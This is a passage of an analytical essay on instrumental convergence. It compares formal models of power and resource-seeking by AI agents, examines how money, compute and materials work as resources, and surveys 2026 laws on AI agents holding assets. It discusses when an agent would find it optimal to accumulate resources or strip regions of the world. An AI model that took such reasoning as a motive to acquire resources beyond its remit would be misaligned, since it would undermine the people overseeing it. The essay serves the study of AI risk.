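The permuted relations are less demanding. The idea behind them is that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to care which outcomes it can influence, only how much it can influence them. But relabelling weakens the conclusion. Suppose one position gives the bridge a chance of ½, the cure ⅓ and the cathedral ⅙. In another position, the agent can choose between two lotteries:

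- bridge ⅓, cure ½, cathedral ⅙
- bridge ⅙, cure ⅔, cathedral ⅙

If one swaps the bridge with the cure, the first position's lottery becomes one of the second position's two, so the second position has more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. Yet every agent that prefers the bridge to the cure chooses the first position, and every agent with the opposite preference chooses the second, so the odds are even. The additional lottery attracts only agents that would have chosen the second position anyway. Permuted interiority excludes such cases by requiring the set to grow in every direction, which also attracts some agents that were almost indifferent before. An agent may still prefer what the smaller set offers, so the choice isn't certain.

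### Why no ranking covers every pair

None of these relations ranks every pair of positions. A numerical score would, and one example is the highest probability the agent could give a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. But Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking, including this one, can predict choices for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

The proof uses two positions. With ten outcomes, they work like this. In the "shield" position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the "lever" position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. (The labels are not Tarsney's.) Two kinds of agent disagree about which is better:

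| Agent | Expected utility with the shield | Expected utility with the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the special one, so neither kind of agent favours particular outcomes in advance. A distribution that meets all three conditions can still consist almost entirely of agents that are easy to please, nearly all of which choose the shield, or almost entirely of agents that are hard to please, which choose the lever. Whichever position a ranking puts first, it makes the wrong prediction for one of these distributions, and ranking the two positions as equal doesn't solve the problem.

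A flood wall prevents damage, and a factory increases what an agent can produce. One can't tell which would give an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

The same difficulty affects the value of money in the shop. The diminishing gains depended on the uniform distribution. For the two extreme kinds of agent, POWER behaves quite differently:

| Items the agent can afford, out of 20 | Uniform rewards | Hard to please | Easy to please |
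|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

If only one item is good, every additional item adds the same amount, 1/20. If only one item is bad, two items are enough, and more money doesn't help. The items are interchangeable in all three distributions.

The disagreement disappears when an agent has absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent, and a position close to it is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-total control than about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for that much and trying to gain power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

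### Random desires and the missing bias towards resources

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a more sceptical conclusion by choosing goals at random in a different way. It assigns a random degree of desirability to each complete way the world could go. These degrees have the same average for every world and are independent, so you can't predict how much an agent likes one world from how much it likes another.

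Under these assumptions, an agent is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the other way round, whatever the two acts are. When there are more than two acts, however, some may be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds three such biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** A gamble averages the values of many worlds, and such an average is rarely as high as the value of the best single world. In one illustration with three acts, the most predictable is the best for 38% of desires and the least predictable for 29%.
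- **Keeping one's desires.** In many simple cases, an agent whose desires change will later choose something that it doesn't want now.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and so on for ten days. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so it lets the first one go with a probability of 90%.

Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, even though the prize example uses the same arithmetic as the shop. The preference for more choices doesn't imply such a bias, Gallow points out, because it favours acts that *may* lead to more choices, even if they don't guarantee any. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the agent's possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so the preference for more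 choices favours playing. By the same reasoning, it could lead an agent to stake its savings on a series of bets.

Getting rid of people might also leave an agent with fewer choices, because other agents create situations in which it has to make decisions. Thorstad uses this point to argue against the accumulation conjecture.

A commenter on a draft of the paper objected that the result about pairs of acts addresses the wrong question. In the commenter's example, a thousand numbers describe the world, an agent can edit them over a million steps, and resources allow larger edits. Nearly every goal would give the agent a reason to acquire resources early, even though any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one.

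A smaller example shows how both can be true. Suppose an agent has four steps and ten switches, all off. It can flip one switch at each step, or spend the first step building a tool that flips up to three switches at each remaining step. It can therefore flip four switches without the tool and nine with it. The agent is equally likely to want each switch on or off, and it cares about some switches more than others. The tool helps if the agent wants at least five switches on, which is true for 62% of goals, and makes no difference otherwise. With 20 switches, the tool helps with 99% of goals.

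The complete plans "build the tool, then flip switches 1 to 9" and "flip switches 1 to 4" have results that differ only in switches 5 to 9. The agent is as likely to be better off with those switches on as off, so each plan is better for half of all goals, in line with Gallow's result. But few agents have to choose between just these two plans. The tool is valuable because agents can choose which switches to flip after building it.

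In this example, an agent's goal depends only on the final positions of the switches. Gallow prefers to let goals depend on everything that happens, including the agent's own actions. For instance, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike interrupting its calculations to gather resources. If every complete history has its own independent value, ending with the same switches on doesn't make two histories any more likely to have similar values. A tool that made each flip more effective without increasing the number of possible plans would then give no advantage.

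This also explains much of the difference between Gallow and Tarsney. If an outcome includes the whole history leading up to it, two branches of a decision tree never share an outcome, just as the rich and poor house buyers didn't. One branch's lotteries can then never include the other's, and only the permuted relations are left. It is reasonable to let agents care about how things come about, but independence is a much stronger assumption. Most goals that anyone could describe would give similar values to two histories that differ only in whether the agent built a tool first. The commenter's objection is therefore a good one for goals that are mainly about results. However, real tools and resources also have effects that are hard to predict, and Gallow's bias against leaving things to chance would count against those.

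### More resources rather than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. All these models depend on some answer to that question. Bostrom's argument seems to need the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The obvious interpretation is that acquiring them makes success more likely, but that requires specifying a baseline for comparison.

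Doing nothing may seem a natural baseline, but it can't be right in general. Suppose a job applicant is certain to get the job unless they pester the department. Doing nothing then guarantees success, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. This splits the claim about resources into several claims, two of which matter most:

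| Claim | True for almost any goal? | Alarming? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes the goal | Yes | Only if the agent has no other choice |
| Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones promotes the goal | No | Yes |

If an agent had to choose between everything and nothing, giving it a basic income could make it safer. Sharadin's counterexample to the second claim is the goal of buying a stick of gum at the corner store right now, which an agent is as likely to achieve with one dollar as with a million. A fortune would be an obstacle for someone whose goal is to belong to the middle class.

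Sharadin considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the goal. For example, counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain. On this account, an extra dollar doesn't promote the goal of buying gum, because having the dollar makes the world no more like one in which the agent has bought gum. But the account would also rule out many ordinary means, and Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with one based on probability. The argument about comparisons is stronger.

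Bostrom could reply, as with the 32 paperclips, that a little more certainty always has some value, but the benefit would be so small that a slight drawback would cancel it. It is harder to say how common such easily satisfied goals are. Sharadin says that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, as calculating digits of π is. The uniform distribution in the shop example doesn't settle this, because it makes every item differ in value, so there is nearly always something better to save for. People who only want gum are more like the easily pleased agents, for which two items were enough.

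Even an agent with open-ended goals may not find it worthwhile to pursue extreme amounts of a resource, just as the impatient robot never found it worthwhile to recharge. Sharadin, for example, would like to have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

Suppose an agent in the shop can either buy one of five items now or first work until it has earned enough to choose from all 20, and that the rewards while working are ½ on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, two steps of work are worthwhile on average over all goals, but three are not. With a discount factor of 0.99, up to 30 steps are worthwhile. As the discount factor approaches 1, which is the case Turner and colleagues' conjecture is about, the loss from any fixed amount of work becomes negligible.

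But patience doesn't remove the risk of failure. If trying to earn more money might leave the agent in a dead end with an average reward of ½, even a perfectly patient agent should, on average, accept a risk of at most 26% to go from 5 items to 20, and at most about 0.5% to go from 20 to 21.

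## Money: acceptance, ownership and prices

The shop in the earlier examples took anyone's coins, kept its prices fixed and stocked everything the agent could want. Economists make similar assumptions when they calculate what money is worth to a buyer. Their result is more exact than the informal claim that money helps with most goals, which makes it easier to see what that claim depends on.

### What a budget is worth

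Let $x$ be a bundle of goods, $p$ the list of their prices and $w$ the buyer's wealth, so that the bundle costs $p\cdot x$. Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, define the indirect utility function as the most utility the buyer can get at those prices with that wealth:

$$v(p,w)=\max_x\,u(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot x\le w.$$

Optimal value in an MDP has the same form. An agent picks the best visit distribution available from its state, just as a buyer picks the best bundle it can afford. But the buyer's budget $w$ is an amount, so the modeller can ask directly what another dollar would add. In an MDP, the modeller would have to find two states that differ only by a dollar and compare their optimal values.

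More wealth never lowers $v$, because the buyer can still afford every bundle that was affordable before. It always raises $v$ if the utility function is continuous and locally non-satiated, which means that close to any bundle there is another the buyer would like better. Such a buyer spends the whole budget and could afford a better bundle with another dollar. At fixed prices, more money therefore helps every buyer of this kind, whatever they want to buy.

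The conditions exclude Sharadin's gum buyer, who wants nothing more after one stick, and a miser, who wants money itself, which is not one of the goods in $x$. Levin and Milgrom also assume people can buy any fraction of a good, whereas an agent in the shop could have ten extra coins and still not be able to afford another item.

Utility functions can't be used to compare how much a dollar helps different people, because the same preferences can have many utility functions, and the gain from another dollar depends on which one the economist picks. POWER averages over goals, so it needs a common scale for all of them. Turner and colleagues get one by drawing every reward function from a single distribution, which is an extra assumption that consumer theory doesn't need.

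If all prices and the buyer's wealth double, $v$ stays the same, because the buyer can afford exactly the same bundles. A liter of fuel holds the same energy whatever anyone charges for it, but a sum of money has no fixed relation to what its owner can do. Dean, in *Consumer Choice 2*, brings this out by asking which of two countries a consumer would rather live in, given the prices and income in each. With some invented numbers:

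| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $100 | $120 |
| Price of a loaf | $1 | $2 |
| Price of a book | $10 | $8 |
| Loaves, if the consumer buys only bread | 100 | 60 |
| Books, if the consumer buys only books | 10 | 15 |

Someone who wants bread is better off in A, despite the lower income, and someone who wants books is better off in B. Neither country's affordable bundles include all of the other's, so neither country is better for every goal. More money is reliably better only when prices are the same.

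### Valuing options before knowing one's tastes

Long before POWER, economists also had a formal account of why people value options. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a set of options and later choose one option from it. A person has a preference for flexibility if they always consider a set at least as good as any smaller set it contains.

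Suppose one restaurant serves only fish, another only steak, and a third serves both. Diners who know that they will want fish should be indifferent between the first and the third. But some people strictly prefer the third restaurant to either of the others. Kreps showed that one can explain such choices by treating the person as uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a set $A$ is then

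$$U(A)=\sum_t \pi_t\,\max_{x\in A}u_t(x),$$

where $t$ runs over the possible tastes and $\pi_t$ is the weight on each. If the diner is equally likely to want either dish, and the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, each single-dish restaurant is worth ½ and the third is worth 1.

If $A$ is the set of bundles a buyer can afford, each maximum in the sum is an indirect utility, so the sum is an expected indirect utility. Nehring (1999) worked out which preferences over uncertain sets of options amount to maximizing this quantity. POWER also averages the best an agent can do on each of many goals.

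The two averages represent different people's uncertainty. Kreps's diner doesn't know what they will want, whereas the agent in Turner and colleagues' model knows its reward function and the observer doesn't. Someone unsure of their own tastes has a reason to keep cash until they find out. An agent with one fixed goal lacks that reason, though it might keep some cash because it is unsure about prices or accidents. A high POWER for wealthy positions is therefore weak evidence that any particular agent will hoard money.

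*Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's idea to problems such as how much to spend now and how much to save. Its solutions take the form of Bellman equations, the same kind of equation that optimal value in an MDP obeys. In these equations, the value of a position is what the agent gets now plus the discounted value of the position it moves to. Unspent money is valuable to a saver partly because they don't yet know what they will want to spend it on.

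Kreps's method leaves open which future tastes a person has in mind, since different sets of tastes can explain the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) uses a richer set of choices to identify an essentially unique set of tastes. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer fewer options. A gambler who leaves a bank card at home, for example, deliberately chooses a smaller budget. Dean lists temptation as one reason people may not rank budgets by the best thing they could buy. The agents in the region model, Turner and colleagues' MDPs and Tarsney's decision trees don't have this problem, because they can count on themselves to choose well later.

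### Acceptance

Indirect utility takes for granted a market that will serve the buyer. Real money depends on at least five things that a barrel of oil in the agent's own tank does not, or not to the same degree. They fit into the models to varying extents:

| Feature of money | Indirect utility | Region model | MDP with POWER | Tarsney's decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others must accept it | Assumed | Can be encoded, one seller at a time | Can be encoded in the transitions | Can be encoded in the branches |
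| The law must recognize the holder | Missing | Missing for the pool; can be encoded for a bank balance | Can be encoded in the states | Can be encoded in the branches |
| Some things are not for sale | Can be encoded as things that wealth doesn't affect | Can be encoded: no tokens permit the purchase | Can be encoded: no purchase leads there | Can be encoded: no spending makes them likelier |
| Prices differ between places and times | Present | Can be encoded, region by region | Can be encoded in the states | Can be encoded in the branches |
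| Large purchases move prices | Ruled out | Can be encoded within a region; missing between regions | Can be encoded in the states | Can be encoded in the branches |

MDPs and decision trees can represent acceptance, ownership and prices, because the modeller can write any rule into the transitions or branches. But if the state records the price of bread, each price gives a different state with its own reward, so the average in POWER will include goals on which expensive bread is good in itself. The house buyer's leftover coins caused the same problem. The region model has stricter rules, so it is more informative to see where they make these features hard to represent.

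The region model represents each seller as a region. For example, to buy a loaf, the agent allocates a coin to the bakery and takes the action "buy", and the bakery keeps the coin and returns the loaf. The modeller decides separately for each seller whether a coin permits the purchase.

A baker takes coins mainly because the baker expects the grocer to take them too. The model cannot represent this dependence, because what happens in a region depends only on that region's state and what the agent does there. A modeller could make a currency collapse by having every shop stop taking coins at step 50, but the grocer's refusal could not spread to the bakery unless the agent carried something from one to the other.

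Purchases also fall outside the theorems about cheap lunches. A cheap lunch returns everything the agent put in at every step, but a baker keeps the coins paid for a loaf. The theorems therefore concern what an agent can take without permanently giving anything up. Under the looser definition suggested earlier, buying a loaf could count as a cheap lunch if the agent had coins to spare.

### Ownership, and what AI agents may hold

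The region model does not distinguish between holding something and owning it. Any token in the pool belongs to the agent. Unallocated tokens always stay in the pool, so they cannot be seized by a court or frozen by a bank.

The modeller could represent a bank as a region that holds the agent's balance. The agent could withdraw money only if the account was open and the agent had a token representing its authority to use it. The argument that more never hurts would then not cover the balance, because the balance is part of the region's state until the agent withdraws it. A court is also difficult to model, because if the agent commits a fraud in one region, the bank's region cannot change in response. The modeller can solve this by merging the bank, the court and the scene of the fraud into one region. But the theorems compare what an agent gains in one region with what it wants in others,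 and each merger leaves fewer regions to compare.

The difference between holding and owning matters for current AI agents. Companies are experimenting with "agentic wallets", software that lets an AI system pay invoices, move investments and make contracts. According to Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, US law attributes every such act to a human or an organization with legal standing, and the system can manage assets but cannot own them.

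Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment and is managed by an AI agent called Luna. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff, and can do all of this without owning the stock.

Several states have moved to prevent AI from owning property. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, lakes, plants and astronomical objects. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that the Oklahoma representative Cody Maynard also proposed a ban, partly so that companies can't blame their software for accidents.

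As introduced, an Ohio bill would go further by stopping AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. The Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* lists the bill as introduced and sent to a House committee, but not passed.

Delaware may do nearly the opposite. A draft bill from June, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of company with an AI agent as its manager. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an agent could raise money or buy companies but probably couldn't set up a limited liability company, because the procedure has too many "human touches", Government Technology reported. Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, founder of the firm Norm AI, argued in Fortune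 (2026) that a legal form would give people a definite entity to bring claims against if an agent did damage.

Under the draft's definitions, the company owns the assets, although WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* describes the agent as able to own assets and file lawsuits. The company has exactly one member, who receives the profits and must be a human or one of several ordinary kinds of Delaware business. The member signs nearly all the official filings, under penalty of perjury. To join the trial program, a business must swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent.

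The draft also limits the agent's spending by requiring the company to always hold a minimum amount, set by the secretary of state, in cash or close equivalents. If the minimum were $20,000 and the company had $50,000 in cash, the agent could spend at most $30,000 before more came in. WHYY reports that the member generally would not be liable for the company's debts, but would be if the company had too little capital or the member used it for fraud or other lawbreaking. As of November 19, 2026, nobody had introduced the bill, though lawmakers may take it up in January.

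In all these arrangements, the agent has access to money only through a person or an ordinary organization. The agent's authority to spend is like a token that somebody else can take back, and the region model's pool has no such tokens.

### Things that money can't buy

Money cannot legally buy a vote or an acquittal, and it cannot buy a sincere friendship at all. Every model can easily represent these limits. In the region model, for instance, the modeller specifies that no set of tokens permits the purchase.

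The consequences for instrumental convergence depend on the model. In Tarsney's model, interiority fails if there is even one outcome that money can't make more likely, so a random agent is no longer certain to choose the richer position.

An agent's POWER may fall only slightly when some outcomes are not for sale. Suppose there are 20 possible outcomes and an agent with unlimited funds can buy any of them. If rewards are uniformly distributed, its POWER is 20/21, or 0.95. If five of the outcomes are not for sale and money is the agent's only means, its POWER is 15/16, or 0.94. The drop is small because the agent can nearly always buy something it likes almost as much. But if each goal rewards only one outcome, POWER falls from 1 to 0.75, because a quarter of the goals are for outcomes that are not for sale. How general-purpose money looks therefore depends on how willing agents are to accept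 substitutes.

### Different prices in different places

Levin and Milgrom treat location as part of a good's description, so wheat in Chicago and the same grade of wheat elsewhere are different goods, each with its own price. One can treat dates the same way.

Price differences can benefit a buyer who is free to choose between them. Suppose the two countries above merged their economies, and income and prices settled halfway between the old ones, at $110, $1.50 a loaf and $9 a book. A consumer could then buy 73 loaves or 12 books. Someone who could choose between the original countries could buy 100 loaves in A or 15 books in B. In general, $v$ has the property that averaging two situations never leaves a buyer better off than the better of the two. But a bread buyer who couldn't leave B would be better off after the merger.

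The region model makes it too easy to move goods between regions. Each region can have its own prices, and the modeller can let them change over time. But the pool has no location, so an agent could buy bread for $1 in A and sell it for $2 in B without paying for transport. It could repeat this until the bakery ran out of bread or the buyers ran out of money. Neither trade is a cheap lunch, although together they make a profit, because the definition applies to each region separately and the agent gives up a coin in A and a loaf in B.

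Changing prices also limit what it means for an agent to accumulate money. A coin in the pool will still be there in a hundred steps, but it will buy half as much if prices have doubled.

### When the buyer raises the price

So far, prices have not depended on what the agent buys. Levin and Milgrom explicitly assume that buyers take prices as given, which also rules out searching for a better price or bargaining for a discount. This is reasonable for somebody buying a loaf of bread, but not for an agent that wants a large part of the world's supply of something.

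Suppose timber costs $10 a tonne when the agent buys almost none, and each tonne it buys raises the price by 10 cents. All its suppliers get the final price. If the agent buys $q$ tonnes, it pays

$$q\,(10+0.1q),$$

so a budget of $w$ dollars buys

$$q=\sqrt{2500+10w}-50.$$

| Budget | Tonnes of timber | Price per tonne | Gain from doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.99 | $10.10 | |
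| $20 | 1.96 | $10.20 | 98% |
| $6,000 | 200 | $30 | |
| $12,000 | 300 | $40 | 50% |
| $24,000 | 442 | $54 | 47% |

Doubling the agent's budget from $10 to $20 gets it almost twice as much timber, but doubling it from $6,000 to $12,000 gets it only 50% more, or 300 tonnes instead of 200. This is because buying the extra 100 tonnes raises the price of every tonne from $30 to $40. The extra tonnes cost $4,000, and the other $2,000 covers the price increase on the first 200. For very large budgets, doubling the money increases the timber by about 41%.

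The result doesn't depend much on every supplier getting the same price. If the agent could pay each supplier the least that supplier would accept, raising its budget from $6,000 to $12,000 would increase the amount it could buy by 54%, from 261 tonnes to 400.

Even if the agent values the thousandth tonne of timber as much as the first, each further dollar is worth less to it than the last because it buys less timber. Buying more raises the price of all the timber it buys, so a little more timber costs it $50 a tonne when it is buying 200 tonnes and $70 a tonne when it is buying 300. An agent with an open-ended goal could therefore find it worthwhile to stop earning money, or to look for a substitute for timber, at a point where it would carry on in a model with fixed prices.

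In the region model, the modeller can make the timber market a region and let its state record how much the agent has bought. But if there are two such regions, the agent can push the price up to $30 in one and still find timber at $10 in the other. In a real market, the second group of sellers would hear about the higher price and raise theirs too. The modeller could again merge the two regions, or let their prices differ.

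Price impact does not make extra money harmful if sellers respond only to purchases. An agent with $12,000 can still spend $6,000 and keep the rest, so it can do everything an agent with $6,000 can. Tarsney's inclusion relation would still rank the two budgets in the same order. But inclusion doesn't measure how much larger one set of options is than another, so by itself it cannot show whether the second $6,000 is worth earning.

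## Compute, energy and materials: physical limits on conversion

A barrel of oil in an agent's own tank is useful whether or not anyone would accept it as payment, so it avoids most of the complications of money. But the agent needs an engine to use the oil, the oil has to be where the engine is, and the agent can burn it only once. Compute, energy and materials differ in several ways from the tokens in the region model's pool, which last indefinitely and which the agent can use in any region at the next step.

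### Compute is a rate

A computer performs a certain number of operations per second, and if it stands idle for an hour, its owner can't save that hour's operations for later. An agent can accumulate computers and store the results of calculations, but it can't accumulate computing itself. In the region model, the modeller should therefore represent the computer as a token that returns after every step. If each hour of computing were a token instead, the agent could leave its tokens unallocated for a century and then use them all in a day.

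Computers also lose value with age, even if they still work. Nvidia's chips improve by about 50% a year, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel launches InferenceMax* (2025), a summary of an interview with the founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. At that rate, a new chip does about 11 times as much as a six-year-old one. Analysts still measure other chips against Nvidia's H100, but by January 2026 it brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

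The old chip performs as many operations as ever, but it can lose value when electricity is limited. If a site has a fixed supply of electricity, and old and new chips draw the same power, each old chip left running takes the place of a new one that would do 11 times the work. At a site with electricity to spare, the old chip would still be worth running.

### Inputs that need each other

AI chips depend on memory and ordinary processors as well as electricity. The world's AI chips had the capacity of over 15 million H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent. The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test* attributes the shortage of AI compute mostly to a limited supply of fast stacked memory. Tom's Hardware's *Arm claims AGI CPU delivers double the performance per rack* notes that AI chips can also sit idle while ordinary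 processors run an agent's tools.

Nvidia's H200 shows how much memory matters. It has the same processor as the H100 and performs no more operations per second, but its memory is larger and faster. As a result, it runs one large language model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. Eight H200s can also hold a bigger model that needs about 1,053 gigabytes, which is too large for the 640 gigabytes on eight H100s.

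Operations per second are therefore a poor measure of what an agent can do with its hardware. In November 2026, the research organization Epoch AI published an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Its *Our latest work* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Even this index leaves out software. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that in a test with one model, Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved about half the throughput the index predicted. The same hardware can also serve many users slowly or a few quickly, as Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains, so no single number describes its output.

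Inputs are complementary if having more of one makes the other more useful. The simplest case is a recipe with fixed proportions. Suppose each running machine needs one chip and one kilowatt, so that an agent with $c$ chips and $p$ kilowatts can run $\min(c,p)$ machines:

| Chips | Kilowatts | Machines running | Gain from one more chip | Gain from one more kilowatt | Gain from one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
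| 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If each chip draws one kilowatt, an agent with six kilowatts can do no more with a thousand chips than with six. As long as no goal depends on idle chips, an agent with a thousand chips has the same POWER and the same set of lotteries as an agent with six. The extra chips do no harm, but they don't help with any goal.

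The region model can represent this recipe easily, since the modeller can permit the action "run" only for sets that contain both a chip and a kilowatt. The recipe also affects when Theorem 2 applies. Suppose an agent has neither chips nor electricity. It is indifferent to two regions, one with chips and the other with electricity, and can take both inputs without giving up any resources. It can run nothing unless it has both, so the theorem applies to each region and every optimal plan takes from both.

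If the agent has the chips it needs and either of the two regions could supply enough electricity, the theorem applies to neither region, because the agent can do equally well without one as long as it can use the other. Every optimal plan takes electricity from at least one of them, but the theorem doesn't establish this. A shortage can also protect a region, because an agent that is short of electricity and can't get more has no reason to take the region's chips.

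### What better algorithms do to the value of a chip

The useful work an hour of computing can do also changes over time. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. A million such answers would have cost an agent about $300,000 at the earlier price and $400 at the later one.

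Better algorithms account for only part of this fall. Chips also improved, and sellers may charge a premium for new capabilities until competitors catch up. The cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, which is consistent with an early premium. As a rough comparison, the price of computing fell hundreds of billions of times over about 60 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. That is about 1.5-fold a year, though the series ends in 2001.

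Estimates also vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found costs falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to the cost of other work.

An agent with a fixed amount of work and no deadline may therefore do better to keep its money than to buy computing early. The case is different for an agent that already owns chips, because better algorithms make those chips more useful too, and for an agent that always wants the best performance available. Developers' demand for compute hasn't fallen as answers have become cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year.

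In the region model, a chip permits the same actions at every step, so the modeller has to represent a better algorithm as a token that permits more actions when the agent allocates it together with a chip. The agent also needs a way to copy the token, as it does with other knowledge. A new algorithm can thus help an agent as much as many extra chips would, without the agent taking anything from another region. However, finding the algorithm may take a lot of computing.

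### Compute for a perfect planner

So far, the agent has used computers to do work, but in the region model it doesn't need them to plan. Suppose an agent wants as many correct digits of π as possible on a sheet of paper, and the region model gives it ten actions, one for writing each digit. Its optimal plan is to write 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and so on, and it finds this plan without calculating anything. To make a computer useful, the modeller would have to forbid the agent from writing any digit that a computer hasn't produced.

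MDPs also leave out the computation needed to find a policy. Optimal value assumes the best possible policy, however long it would take to find, so more computing power can't raise it unless it also makes new actions available. Turner and colleagues' second version of POWER counts only what the agent knows how to do. It can represent the benefit of finding a better policy, but not how much computation the search would take.

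A small change to the shop example shows the effect of limited computing power. Suppose there are a million plans, with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent has time to evaluate only $k$ of them before it acts. The best of $k$ plans has an average value of $k/(k+1)$, so the agent gets 0.5 on average if it evaluates one plan, 0.91 if it evaluates ten and 0.99 if it evaluates a hundred. More computing power gives the agent more plans to choose from, just as more money gives it more choice in the shop, and the gains diminish in the same way. A perfect planner averages 0.999999 however much computing power it has, because it is assumed to evaluate every plan.

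Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two extensions that would address this. The first is to model bounded agents, which must rely on heuristics and approximations. Besides the incentive to acquire computing power, such a model might reveal incentives to learn logical truths that are hard to compute and to become more rational. They also argue that a powerful enough approximation of a perfect maximizer would very probably strip any region that the perfect maximizer would, if it could figure out how. But they acknowledge that their model can't show when a particular bounded agent would start stripping a region.

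The second extension is to embed the agent in its environment. The region model's agent acts on the universe from outside, and no region contains the hardware it runs on. In the Bit Universe, the agent could burn every bit and still choose its next action perfectly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that a modeller can imitate death by making all the agent's later actions ineffective once certain regions reach certain states. They would prefer a model in which the agent is part of the world, and suggest Orseau and Ring's "space-time embedded intelligence" and "reflective oracles", a framework for agents that reason about an environment containing them, as starting points.

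Embedding the agent in its environment would change how a model treats resources as well as survival. An embedded agent would have to divide its matter and energy between thinking and acting, so a plan that uses all the energy in reach would leave it unable to keep operating. It might also have reason to take a region's resources just to work out what to do with the rest.

### Place, purity and irreversible use

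Chemistry offers a more exact account of materials, and Fritz uses it as the first example in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*. A resource is a collection of molecules, and it can be converted into another collection if a series of chemical reactions turns the first into the second. Fritz leaves out transport and decay by imagining that each molecule sits in its own box, that an operator can bring any boxes together at will, and that a molecule never decomposes inside its box.

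The boxes also remove the problem of purity. Hydrogen peroxide slowly decomposes into water and oxygen, and acetanilide slows this further. In Fritz's theory, adding acetanilide to the collection can't interfere with the reaction, because it stays in its box while the peroxide reacts. In a real tank it would be dissolved in the peroxide, and the operator would have to remove it first. Similarly, a hillside may contain as many copper atoms as a coil of wire, but only the wire is ready to carry a current. A modeller has to use different tokens for ore and metal and specify the equipment and energy needed to turn one into the other.

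Chemical reactions preserve atoms, so an agent that scatters its copper can in principle collect it again. Using energy is irreversible in a stricter sense. An engine can do work by letting heat flow from a hot body to a cold one, but once the two are equally warm, it can get no more work from them, even though no energy has disappeared. This is why Omohundro lists free energy as a resource instead of energy in general. In the Bit Universe, burning a bit likewise turns it into an X permanently.

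The Bit Universe does not include transport. The agent can spend a unit of energy from one region in any other without loss. In the earlier example, an agent that was indifferent to region $h$ burned its four bits and used the energy in region $g$, which started as 0000. Suppose some of the energy is lost on the way:

| Units that arrive, out of 4 | Best final state of $g$ | Utility | Utility if the agent leaves $h$ alone |
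|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1111 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1110 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 111X | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 110X | 2 | 2 |

If only one unit arrives, it does not change the agent's utility, because the agent can set two bits without it. Leaving $h$ alone is then one of the agent's optimal plans, even though it could still collect energy there. Distance can therefore protect a region that would otherwise be worth stripping, but only if the losses are large enough.

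### Conversion rates

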